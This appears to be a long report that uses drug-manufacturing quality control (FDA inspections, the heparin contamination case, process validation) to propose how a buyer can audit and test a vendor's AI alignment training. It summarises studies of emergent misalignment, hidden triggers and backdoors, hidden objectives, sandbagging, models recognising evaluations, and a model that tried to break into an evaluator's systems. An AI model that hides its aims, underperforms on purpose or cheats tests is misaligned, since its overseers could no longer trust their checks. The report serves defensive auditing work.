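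Long gaps between visits are harder to fix. FDA made 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). That was 36% fewer than in 2019, and about one for every four plants on its list. The pandemic had also left a backlog. In FDA's plan for fiscal 2022, more than 80% of routine inspections were of plants it had never inspected or had not inspected for five years, which left less time for the plants it thought riskiest.

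A company can fill such gaps by auditing itself, but Emergent did not always do so. PBS reports that FDA investigators once asked why another of its Baltimore plants had "an unwritten policy of not conducting routine compliance audits".

Language barriers also weaken inspections. FDA has often relied on translators supplied by the plant under inspection, and it can't judge their competence or independently confirm that they have translated everything. By May 2024 the agency had begun a trial with independent interpreters. An auditor of training would depend on the vendor in much the same way if they read only the vendor's dashboard or asked the vendor's own AI model to summarize the logs.

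Some companies delay or withhold what an inspector asks for. FDA can take action against a company that does this, as it did with Tentamus, but a customer has only the rights in its contract. After the mix-up in Baltimore, BARDA sent Emergent questions about the possible causes. An Emergent executive suggested a reply that thanked BARDA and promised details later, through Johnson & Johnson. Emergent told AstraZeneca, whose virus was the contaminant, about the problem ten days after learning of it.

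### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor may also have a reason to overlook problems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

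The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. Each factory in the new system got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule and how much from the repeat measurements. A buyer who copies only the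 payment rule may see a smaller improvement.

Familiarity can have a similar effect even when no money is involved. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), Ball, Siemsen and Shah compared FDA inspections of medical-device plants with later product recalls. They found that recalls became more likely when the same investigator kept returning to the same plant, and they recommended rotating investigators. Rotation works only if there are enough good investigators, though, and GAO found that FDA was losing experienced ones faster than it could replace them.

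### What a certificate covers

Most AI buyers ask a vendor for a certificate instead of sending someone to inspect the vendor. The certificate summarizes somebody else's audit, and the vendor has usually chosen and paid the auditor.

The most common document in American technology purchasing is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against published criteria. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, typically several months. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside auditor certifies a company after checking that it identifies its security risks, decides how to treat them and reviews the results.

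These documents are useful because a vendor that can't control who logs in to its systems can't keep a trustworthy training record. But neither document requires anyone to read a rating or try to cheat a grader. Processing integrity comes closest, since it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Quillon's reward model would have met that test because it accurately applied the rule about leaving users calm.

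The March 2026 breach at Mercor shows how little a certificate can guarantee, even about security. The attackers got in through a library called LiteLLM, but an auditor who had examined Mercor's systems a few months earlier would probably have found a harmless copy of it. The auditor would have done better to ask how quickly Mercor could list every outside component it used and cut one off. Meta's pause in its work with Mercor protected its later data, but not what the attackers already had.

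ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that auditors for the standard check whether management processes exist, and that the standard does not address whether staff understand their work. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover model development. Anthropic had been certified since 2025 when it discovered in 2026 that it had been training on faulty environments.

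### Two proposals for auditing AI developers

Two recent papers propose more thorough audits. One of them, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

The first level, AAL-1, matches the best current practice. The auditor relies mostly on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. Over several months, the auditor could review training processes, computing use and internal records, and interview staff. AAL-3 would rely on still fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels aren't yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 for advanced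 AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

Most of the visits to Bayview ranked low by this standard. FDA's April 2021 inspection was the first to rely heavily on evidence that Emergent's staff hadn't written, such as badge records and camera footage.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions no longer apply. Many of the contributors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they stand to benefit from more audits. Even so, their case for independence fits the evidence from Gujarat.

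AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, and Bodkin and colleagues worry that nobody will understand the result well enough to notice a fault. They propose comprehension audits, which test whether people understand the work they are responsible for. An outside auditor picks one piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and studies it without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them to a meeting with too little notice to cram. For perhaps 90 minutes, they explain what they did and why, how it can fail, and what the results showed. They may use AI to find a file but not to answer a question.

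Someone in the group must be able to explain each important aspect of the work, except what is happening inside the model, which no one in the field knows. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated fails, a whole unit can lose its authority to release models.

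Bodkin and colleagues propose that an auditor check randomly chosen pieces of a team's work. If the team doesn't understand a quarter of its work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If the share is 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. They therefore want auditors to look for warning signs as well, such as large changes that attracted few comments from reviewers. They support the proposal with data on declining code review in open-source projects, which is evidence of the problem but doesn't show that the audits would solve it.

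Both proposals are about the companies that develop advanced models, so a buyer would have to write similar rights into its vendor contracts. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving embedded outside auditors access to their work. If those auditors examine only the company itself, they won't see how its vendors produce the data and environments it buys.

### An audit for Quillon

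If Fernhill audits Quillon, the auditor should start with records that nobody wrote for an auditor, such as login times, job scheduler records and the computing bill. These are the closest equivalent to Bayview's badge readers. If a Quillon reviewer approved 400 ratings while logged in for only 20 minutes, an average of three seconds each, the approval form would look perfect, but the login times would show the problem.

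Some of those records will contain other customers' secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read these records on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then tell Fernhill that a shared grader is faulty without revealing who else uses it. The auditor should also choose which nurses to interview, and bring an interpreter if needed.

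Surprise inspections are easier to arrange for model training than for tablet manufacturing. The contract could let the auditor name any run from the past year and get its full record within two hours, which leaves the vendor little time to clean it up. The auditor could also watch the job scheduler and turn up, in person or online, during a run, which would avoid Woodcock's problem of the idle plant. One visit a year could still be by appointment, so that senior staff are there to answer questions.

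Quillon should have no say in who audits it. Fernhill could draw a name at random from a list of qualified firms and pay a fixed fee, whatever the findings. A second firm would repeat about a fifth of the checks, since repeat measurements may have made the difference in Gujarat. These steps would remove Quillon's influence over the auditor but not Fernhill's. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca were free to act on their audits but chose to continue because they wanted the product. The auditor should therefore send its report to Fernhill's quality unit and board at the same time, so that the people with a launch date to meet aren't the only ones who read it.

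The audit team would need somebody who has trained models and a clinician who can judge the ratings. A security specialist alone could confirm that the rating instructions were in a protected folder without noticing that the third page was dangerous. No auditor should lead more than two audits of Quillon in a row.

At least one session should be a comprehension audit. A job as small as Fernhill's may involve only a dozen important decisions, so the auditor could ask about all of them. For example, the auditor could ask why Dana Reyes halved the learning rate after update 120, why an answer should leave the user feeling calm, and what it should do for a user who ought to be alarmed. If nobody at Quillon or Fernhill could answer the last question, they would have found the fault before training began.

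The contract matters most after the audit, because the auditors at Bayview had already found enough to justify stopping. For each serious finding, the auditor should write down what evidence would settle it and never accept a plan alone. If reviewers have been approving ratings unread, for example, the auditor could hide 20 obvious errors among the next 500 ratings and require the reviewers to catch at least 18. Reviewers who still caught only half of such errors on average would have almost no chance of passing. Until the reviewers pass, Quillon could go on experimenting, but Fernhill would release nothing that depends on those ratings. Any exception should require the signature of a named Fernhill manager.

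For large projects, Fernhill could also keep someone at Quillon permanently. Johnson & Johnson did this at Bayview after the mix-up. In April 2021, the company's observer saw workers cross a line meant to keep contamination out. Emergent cleaned the area, and the observer then saw people cross the line again. Someone who visited once a year would probably have missed this. Few buyers of small fine-tuning jobs could afford a permanent observer, though several might share the cost.

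Finally, the audit should expire when Quillon's work changes. Emergent had spent more than eight years mainly on research before it took on two vaccines at once, and it began using the shared weighing room six months after its customers' audits. Quillon would have to tell the auditor before it doubled its number of raters, moved to a new training platform or let a second customer use an environment built for the first. The auditor would then decide which earlier conclusions still held, and Fernhill would not rely on the others until someone had rechecked them.

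## Can the buyer simply test the finished model?

Drug makers test their finished products, but FDA doesn't accept those tests as enough. Fernhill might still prefer to skip the vendor audit, give the finished model a hard enough test and release it if it passes, because audits take months and Emergent's customers ignored what their auditors found.

### What a sample of vials can show

Suppose 1% of the vials in a batch of an injectable drug contain live microbes, and the manufacturer tests 20 of them. The chance of finding at least one bad vial is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, so the batch would pass more than four times out of five. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the manufacturer would need to test about 300 vials, which is also the number of comparisons in Fernhill's sample.

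A contamination rate of 1% would be a disaster for a drug injected into the blood. The usual target for drugs sterilized in their final containers is no more than one contaminated vial in a million. Showing that a drug meets this target by testing alone would take about 3 million clean vials, and testing a vial destroys it.

The United States Pharmacopeia (USP) sets official quality standards for American drugs. Its *Sterility Tests* warns that a pass means only that the laboratory found no microbes in the sample it examined, under the conditions of the test. According to USP's *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, manufacturers have to base their assurance of sterility on a sterilization process they have shown to work.

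Evidence about a process can support a claim that would take too many samples to test directly. Suppose steam kills 90% of the toughest spores every minute, and a vial starts with 100 of them. On average, one spore per vial survives after two minutes, and one per million vials after eight. The manufacturer can measure the killing rate early on, while there are still enough survivors to count, and use it to calculate how many would survive the full eight minutes. It then only has to check that every batch got eight minutes at the right temperature.

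### Process validation

FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) defines validation as collecting and evaluating data to establish that a process is "capable of consistently delivering quality product". American law requires validation, which has three stages. In the first, the manufacturer designs the process and learns which variations matter, for example by running planned experiments that change the temperature and the ingredient lot.

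The second stage tests the design at full scale. Ordinary staff make commercial batches on the real equipment under normal conditions, following a written protocol that sets the tests and limits in advance. They take more samples than usual, and they can't leave out bad data without a documented scientific reason. The manufacturer must complete this stage before it sells the drug. In the third stage, staff keep collecting data for as long as the company makes the product, to check that the process still works as materials, equipment and people change.

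Companies used to treat three good batches in a row as proof that a manufacturing process worked. Yang points out in *Process Validation* that three successes don't establish how likely later batches are to pass. A process that worked only 37% of the time would still produce three good batches about once in 20 attempts (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05). The 2011 guidance therefore puts more weight on understanding the process and monitoring it afterwards.

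Validation assumes that the manufacturer has a fixed specification and a process it can repeat. Alignment training has only part of each.

Fernhill can set a limit for some behaviour, such as recommending urgent care in 95% of emergencies, but not for every kind of conversation a frightened person might start. FDA says close control of the process is essential when a manufacturer can't readily measure a quality or can't define it well. Fernhill therefore has reason to look harder at the training when good behaviour is difficult to specify.

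Fernhill's job, at 188 updates, is small enough for Quillon to repeat exactly, but an exact repeat only confirms the record of that run. To validate the recipe, Quillon would have to vary the things that will change in later jobs, such as the random seed, the nurses and the lot of ratings. If five such runs all produced passing models, Fernhill could be 95% confident only that the recipe works more than 55% of the time. Fernhill would learn more from the models' scores than from the number that passed. Five models that scored between 97% and 98% on emergencies would be more reassuring than five that scored between 95% and 100%.

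A large developer may do its biggest training run only once, and by the next run it has changed the base model, the data and the graders. It can try the recipe on small models first, just as FDA lets drug companies learn from pilot batches. But FDA wants companies to base the decision to sell on data from full-scale batches, because a process can behave differently at full size.

However, some of the work that goes into a large run is repeated. A vendor may produce thousands of RL tasks or dozens of lots of ratings by the same method. A buyer could validate that method by ordering several full-size lots from the vendor's ordinary workers, with the limits agreed beforehand, even if it can never validate the run itself.

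### Heparin that passed its tests

Heparin stops blood from clotting, and hospitals give it to patients having dialysis or heart surgery. Manufacturers make it from pig intestines, largely from China. Small workshops extract the crude material, and firms called consolidators mix lots from many workshops and resell them.

In early January 2008, American health officials learned that dialysis patients were having severe allergic reactions. GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010) gives the dates. On 9 January, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told FDA that heparin from Baxter, which supplied about half the American market, might be responsible. Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January. It recalled the rest of its heparin vials on 29 February, after FDA had made sure this wouldn't cause a shortage. On 17 March, FDA identified the contaminant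 as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a chemically altered form of a cheap arthritis supplement. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012), Baxter and 14 other American companies recalled at least 11 drugs and 72 medical devices.

OSCS also slows clotting, and FDA (2008) said at a briefing that it looked like heparin in the standard tests. Congressional staff reported an FDA official's estimate that OSCS cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin (Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, *The Heparin Disaster*, 2008). FDA believes that somebody added OSCS for profit but never found out where. If FDA is right, somebody exploited a weakness in the heparin tests, much as a model exploits a weakness in a bad grader.

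The number of deaths is uncertain. FDA's *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin* lists 246 reports of patients who died after receiving heparin between January 2007 and May 2008. In 149 of them, the patient had allergic symptoms or low blood pressure, the signs that had prompted the recalls. Only three reports from 2006 mentioned such signs. January and February 2008 were the worst months, with a total of 99 deaths, 61 of which involved those signs.

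The congressional staff put the death toll at 81 or more. But GAO found that FDA couldn't link any particular death to contaminated heparin. Many of the patients were already very ill, and only 13 of the 94 death reports that FDA studied closely included the drug's lot number.

Control of the process had failed as well. The active ingredient came from a plant called Changzhou SPL, which FDA should have inspected before approving it in 2004. According to the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, an FDA employee picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a drop-down menu by mistake. FDA had inspected the other plant in 2002, so it decided that no visit was necessary. Baxter knew that FDA had never inspected its supplier. It audited the plant itself in September 2007 and later accepted that the plant had dealt with the problems found in the audit. Five months after the audit, FDA inspectors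 found that the plant couldn't show that its process removed impurities and had no adequate system for evaluating its crude heparin suppliers.

The staff conceded that an inspection in 2004 could not have detected a contaminant that reached the supply in 2007. But it might have exposed the weakness that mattered, poor control of suppliers. Someone would still have had to trace the crude heparin back to the workshops.

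On 6 March, FDA published tests that could detect the contamination. Those tests would detect OSCS again, but they might not detect a different imitation of heparin. By June 2010, FDA had found OSCS in three of 141 samples of imported heparin.

The heparin case also shows that a fault can go unnoticed until a product is widely used. Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues think it likely that millions of Americans received contaminated heparin (*Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, 2014). Early in the crisis, the FDA counted nearly 350 reports of bad reactions in about two months, when hospitals were buying more than a million multiple-dose vials a month. Many reactions probably went unreported, but a trial in a few hundred patients could still easily have found nothing.

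### Ten million conversations

Fernhill has one advantage over a drug manufacturer because asking a model a question doesn't use it up. Suppose Fernhill runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous answers. By the rule it used for sampling ratings, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%.

If the service handles ten million conversations a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 dangerous answers. To lower that limit to ten a year, Fernhill would need 3 million conversations without a failure. It could probably afford the computing, but it would need an AI grader to read the answers. A grader that wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand would leave Fernhill's clinicians with 3,000 false alarms. If the grader missed half of the dangerous answers, 3,000 apparently clean conversations would rule out only failure rates above 0.2%, rather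 than 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If Fernhill's test team writes 30 questions and has a program reword each of them 100 times, it has 3,000 conversations but not much more information than 30 would give. In the worst case, where the model responds the same way to every rewording of a question, the limit is about 10%.

The limit also doesn't apply to conversations unlike those in the test. Suppose 2% of users type in a panic, with half the words misspelled, and the model gives 10% of them dangerous advice. That would be 20,000 dangerous answers a year. A test team that wrote all its questions in correctly spelled English might see no such answers.

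Sterilization kills microbes at a known rate, so a manufacturer can calculate how many survive even when there are too few to count. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a similarly predictable pattern in models. They measured how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer, and found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably as they added questions. This let them forecast some failures at up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. Fernhill could use the method to decide how worried to be about a near miss. But the method assumes that later questions resemble the tested ones, and a model, unlike a spore, can behave differently for different customers.

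### Faults outside the subject of the training

Fernhill's test would concentrate on medicine, because that is what it paid Quillon to teach. But training on one subject can change how a model behaves in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it recommended dangerous things to bored users and argued that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

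Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same insecure code, but with requests explaining that the user needed it for a computer security class. That copy did not become misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the problem. The misaligned copy seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant harming people who trusted it. The 20% figure comes from questions the researchers chose because they brought out the effect, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

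A third experiment is more worrying for a buyer who relies on testing. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time when the marker was present, but less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. A model like that could easily get through Fernhill's 3,000 conversations without a failure.

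Later work found the effect with training data closer to Fernhill's business. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports it in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Some of these models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Quillon's soothing ratings are much milder than deliberately bad advice and may have had no such effect. Fernhill would find out only by asking the model about subjects other than health.

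*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looks for the cause inside the model. It describes a pattern of internal activity, associated with toxic characters in fiction and elsewhere, that grew stronger in the misaligned models. In some mixtures of good and bad data, the pattern rose when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model's answers still looked fine. The team also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. A vendor that catches the problem can therefore repair it with little data, but someone has to be able to look inside the model to get the earliest warning.

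### Traits that a reader can't see in the data

Reading the training data would have exposed the insecure code and the bad medical advice, but it doesn't always help. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write thousands of lists of numbers. They kept only the plain lists and trained a second copy of the original model on them. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

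They repeated the experiment with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The model trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from ordinary sources.

The transfer seems to happen because, when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate any output of the other moves its weights in the same direction, so it picks up other traits along with the numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small update. The transfer mostly failed when the two models had different origins. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) also found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

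Given these limits, Fernhill can ask which model wrote any machine-made data in a lot, and refuse data from a relative of its own base model unless it trusts that relative's behaviour. It would also have to ask about undeclared model use, since a nurse who pastes questions into a chatbot might be using such a relative.

Two results from late 2026 suggest that screening data before training isn't enough either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data to poisoned data can make the harm worse.

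### What access to weights and data is worth

A buyer that receives a checkpoint can examine the model's weights, but one that rents the model through a vendor's service can only send it prompts. The best evidence on how much this matters is an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025).

Researchers gave a model the secret aim of pleasing reward models by exploiting their quirks. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 such quirks, for example that reward models like recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of the quirks and to deny doing so. The model also exploited the remaining quirks, which it had only read about, and this is good evidence that it had learned the general aim.

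Four teams who knew nothing about this training had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They searched the data for suspicious themes, questioned the model, and in some cases examined features of its internal activity. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the aim.

Four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The data also contained documents that nearly stated the secret, which a real vendor's data probably wouldn't. Marks and colleagues later got the model to reveal its aim by having it write the user's side of a conversation. Ordinary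 chat services don't usually allow that, so even this method needs more access than most customers have.

Access to weights doesn't guarantee success. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar game at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). One team trained models to hide some of their abilities, and another tried to tell them from normal models. The second team couldn't do this reliably, either by questioning the models or by examining their internal activity. More training worked best, because a single correct demonstration was enough to bring the hidden ability back. But it also improved some of the normal models, which made them look suspicious.

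This is still a strong reason for a buyer to secure a contractual right to both the weights and the data. Comparing, probing and retraining a model all require its weights. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors of AI developers to have access to model internals, and point out that even rigorous tests of a model can't support every claim about its safety. If Fernhill's base model belonged to a developer that wouldn't release the weights, Fernhill could ask for an independent auditor to run the comparisons on the developer's premises.

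### Models that suspect a test

Staff at Emergent removed warning tags before FDA's tour because they knew the agency was coming. A model that recognizes a test might also behave better than usual. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

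Good results are harder to interpret when a model suspects a test, even though the suspicion doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Many careful people would give the same answer about chest pain in an exam as they would to a neighbour. Suppose Fernhill's model mentioned a possible test in 96% of 3,000 clean conversations. If Fernhill counted only the other 120, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. Even in some of those 120, the model might have suspected a test without writing it down.

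Fernhill's model would probably be less likely than Mythos to identify a conversation as a test, because questions about rashes and tablets look much the same in a test as in real life. Fernhill could make its tests more realistic by replaying real conversations, with the users' consent and their names removed, and by using the same instructions and tools as the live service. It could also read the reasoning the model writes before each answer, and compare the conversations where that reasoning mentions a test with those where it doesn't.

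Access to the weights also helps a buyer check whether a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes finding and suppressing internal activity associated with being in a test. Some kinds of bad behaviour then became more common, which suggests that recognizing the test had been improving the model's results.

Models can also cheat on the test. AISI describes a cybersecurity evaluation that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because its monitor may miss some attempts. Fernhill should therefore keep its answer key where the model can't reach it, and read a sample of passing conversations as well as the failures.

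### An acceptance test that Quillon hasn't seen

Before writing any questions, Fernhill has to decide how many failures it will allow. Allowing no failures in 3,000 conversations or one failure in 4,750 gives the same upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. But the longer test is fairer to Quillon, because it rejects a fairly good model, one that fails once in 10,000 conversations, only about 8% of the time, compared with about 26% for the shorter test.

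Here is what the whole test might look like:

| Part of the test | What Fernhill runs | Limit set in advance | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 400 new questions from doctors who had no part in the training | At least 95% of answers recommend urgent care | Answers that soothe when they should alarm |
| Dangerous advice | 4,750 separate conversations drawn from real use | At most one answer that talks a patient out of needed care | Failure rates above about 0.1% |
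| Other subjects | 500 questions about money, law, power and the model's own aims, also put to the base model | No clear increase in bad answers over the base model | Emergent misalignment |
| Changed conditions | 1,000 of the same conversations with different dates, languages, formats and instructions | No clear increase in dangerous answers | Behaviour that depends on the setting, and some hidden triggers |
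| Internal activity | The base model and the finished one, on the same inputs | An engineer explains every large change | Changes that don't yet show in the answers |
| Trial release | 1% of users for two weeks, with clinicians on call | Fernhill withdraws the model after any dangerous answer | Questions nobody thought of |

The trial comes last, because patients shouldn't use a model that has failed any other part. At a rate of ten million conversations a year, the trial would cover about 3,800 conversations. A model that failed in 0.1% of conversations would give about four dangerous answers during the trial, so Fernhill would need a monitor to hold back suspect replies before patients read them.

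Fernhill should run the test on its own machines. If it sent the questions to a model on Quillon's servers, Quillon could keep them and train on them. Fernhill should also write new questions for every resubmission, or Quillon could pick the checkpoint that happened to do best on the old ones.

Doctors who had no part in the training should write the emergency questions, because Fernhill's own clinicians approved the rule about leaving users calm. If those clinicians also wrote the test and the marking guide, they might give full marks to answers that the rule had made dangerous.

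The hardest fault to rule out is a trigger that nobody on the test team knows. Testing with different dates and languages would catch a few obvious triggers, but a trigger could be any phrase, and no test can include every phrase. Fernhill has the best chance of finding one in the training data, because the phrase would normally have to appear there many times for the model to learn it. A dishonest vendor would leave those examples out of the data it handed over. Fernhill would then have to rely on its count of the pairs and on repeating the updates.

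## What would make buyers and vendors keep to the rules?

Fernhill can require all of these tests and records in its contract with Quillon, but both companies may be tempted to skip some of them when a launch date gets close. Emergent's customers went ahead despite their own auditors' findings, even though federal law applied to the plant. A buyer of alignment training usually has only its contract to rely on.

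### What gives the drug rules their force

A drug made outside CGMP is legally adulterated, so a company that ships it across state lines commits a crime even if the drug passes every test. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone meant to break the law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse. He had left the cleaning to subordinates, but the Court held him responsible because he had the authority to prevent the problem. The same statute covers drugs, though such prosecutions are rare and his fine was only $250. Penalties for fraud are much larger. In 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, pleaded guilty to felonies involving adulterated drugs and agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties.

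FDA can stop imports without going to court. It can refuse a drug that merely appears to be adulterated, and it can put a factory on an import alert, which lets its staff hold every shipment without testing it. The factory stays on the alert until it persuades FDA that it has fixed its problems.

FDA can also withhold approval of a new drug because of conditions at a contractor's plant. In June 2023 it declined to approve a higher-dose version of Regeneron's eye drug Eylea. Regeneron said the only reason was FDA's review of an inspection at the contractor that filled the vials. FDA approved the drug about two months later. A delay like that can cost a company much more than an audit, so every customer has a financial reason to check its contractor, even if it doesn't expect FDA to prosecute anyone.

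No regulator has to approve an alignment vendor before its customers release a model, so Quillon's failings would delay Fernhill's launch only if Fernhill's own quality unit insisted on a delay.

### When closing a factory does more harm

When FDA found torn and acid-soaked records at an Intas plant in late 2022, the plant was making about half of the US supply of cisplatin, an old, cheap cancer drug. Intas stopped production, and FDA declared a shortage in February 2023. In April it declared a shortage of carboplatin, which Intas also made and doctors often use instead of cisplatin. That spring the National Comprehensive Cancer Network surveyed 27 American cancer centres and found that 93% were short of carboplatin and 70% were short of cisplatin. FDA allowed imports of cisplatin from Qilu, a Chinese company that had no American approval for it, but the cisplatin shortage did not officially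 end until June 2024.

FDA can avoid such shortages by exempting particular drugs from an import ban. In June 2025 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported that since 2013 FDA had let more than 20 banned foreign factories keep sending some of their products, covering more than 150 drugs or ingredients. ProPublica also found that FDA did not regularly test these drugs or use the complaints it had collected to check whether the drugs were harming people. FDA replied that the exemptions prevented shortages, and that the factories had to do extra testing with outside oversight before shipping.

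FDA's policy is defensible when the alternative is no chemotherapy. But extra tests on finished drugs can miss a lot, as the heparin case showed, and FDA had already found these factories' own controls inadequate.

A buyer of alignment training such as Fernhill could face the same choice if its only large supplier of specialist ratings turned out to have altered some of them. The choice would usually be easier for Fernhill, because it can keep its current model in service and postpone the new one, whereas a cancer patient can't wait a year for treatment. It would be harder if the current model had a dangerous fault that only the suspect vendor could repair quickly. Fernhill could then exempt that one repair from the suspension, in writing and with an expiry date, and have a second firm review every rating.

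### Why careful suppliers lose business

In *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages* (2013), Janet Woodcock of the FDA and the economist Marta Wosinska traced drug shortages to the way hospitals buy. They argued that hospitals choose mainly on price because they treat approved generic versions of a drug as interchangeable and can't see which factory is well run. A manufacturer that replaces ageing equipment can't charge more for its drug, and one that puts off the work can undercut it. Eventually the neglected equipment fails and production stops. An FDA-led task force later examined 163 drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017 and found that 62% of the shortages followed manufacturing or quality problems.

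The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in 1970, with used cars as his example. Suppose a careful lot of ratings costs a vendor $130,000 to produce and is worth $200,000 to a buyer, while a careless lot costs $100,000 and is worth $110,000. A buyer that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value. If half the lots are careful, the average is $155,000 and both kinds of vendor can make a profit. If only one lot in five is careful, the average falls to $128,000, which is less than a careful lot costs to produce. Careful vendors must then lower their standards or leave the market, even though buyers would pay enough for careful work if they could recognize it.

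AI developers can judge what they buy better than hospitals can, because they can use ablations to assess, at least partly, what a vendor's data is worth and pay accordingly. This should improve the skills developers measure, most often coding or office work. It does little for a vendor that spends money on keeping accurate logs or explaining the specification to its raters, because those rarely change a benchmark score.

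The task force's main remedy was to make quality visible by rating how well each factory manages it. FDA has since tested such ratings with volunteer manufacturers. In AI, the closest equivalent so far may be the published audits of Xiaomi's training environments. Outsiders could do these audits only because Xiaomi had released the environments. A vendor that sells privately to a few developers avoids such scrutiny.

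### What European law asks of AI suppliers

The EU's AI Act has two provisions that bear on vendors. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep a documented quality management system that covers design control, data management, change management, the responsibilities of managers and staff, and testing before, during and after development. The article mentions security of supply but sets out no procedure for qualifying a supplier.

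Article 25(4) adds a requirement for a written agreement with suppliers. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 25(4)*, the EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, and in doing so must consider the contractual requirements of particular sectors. The office could therefore borrow from drug quality agreements if it wrote terms for medical AI.

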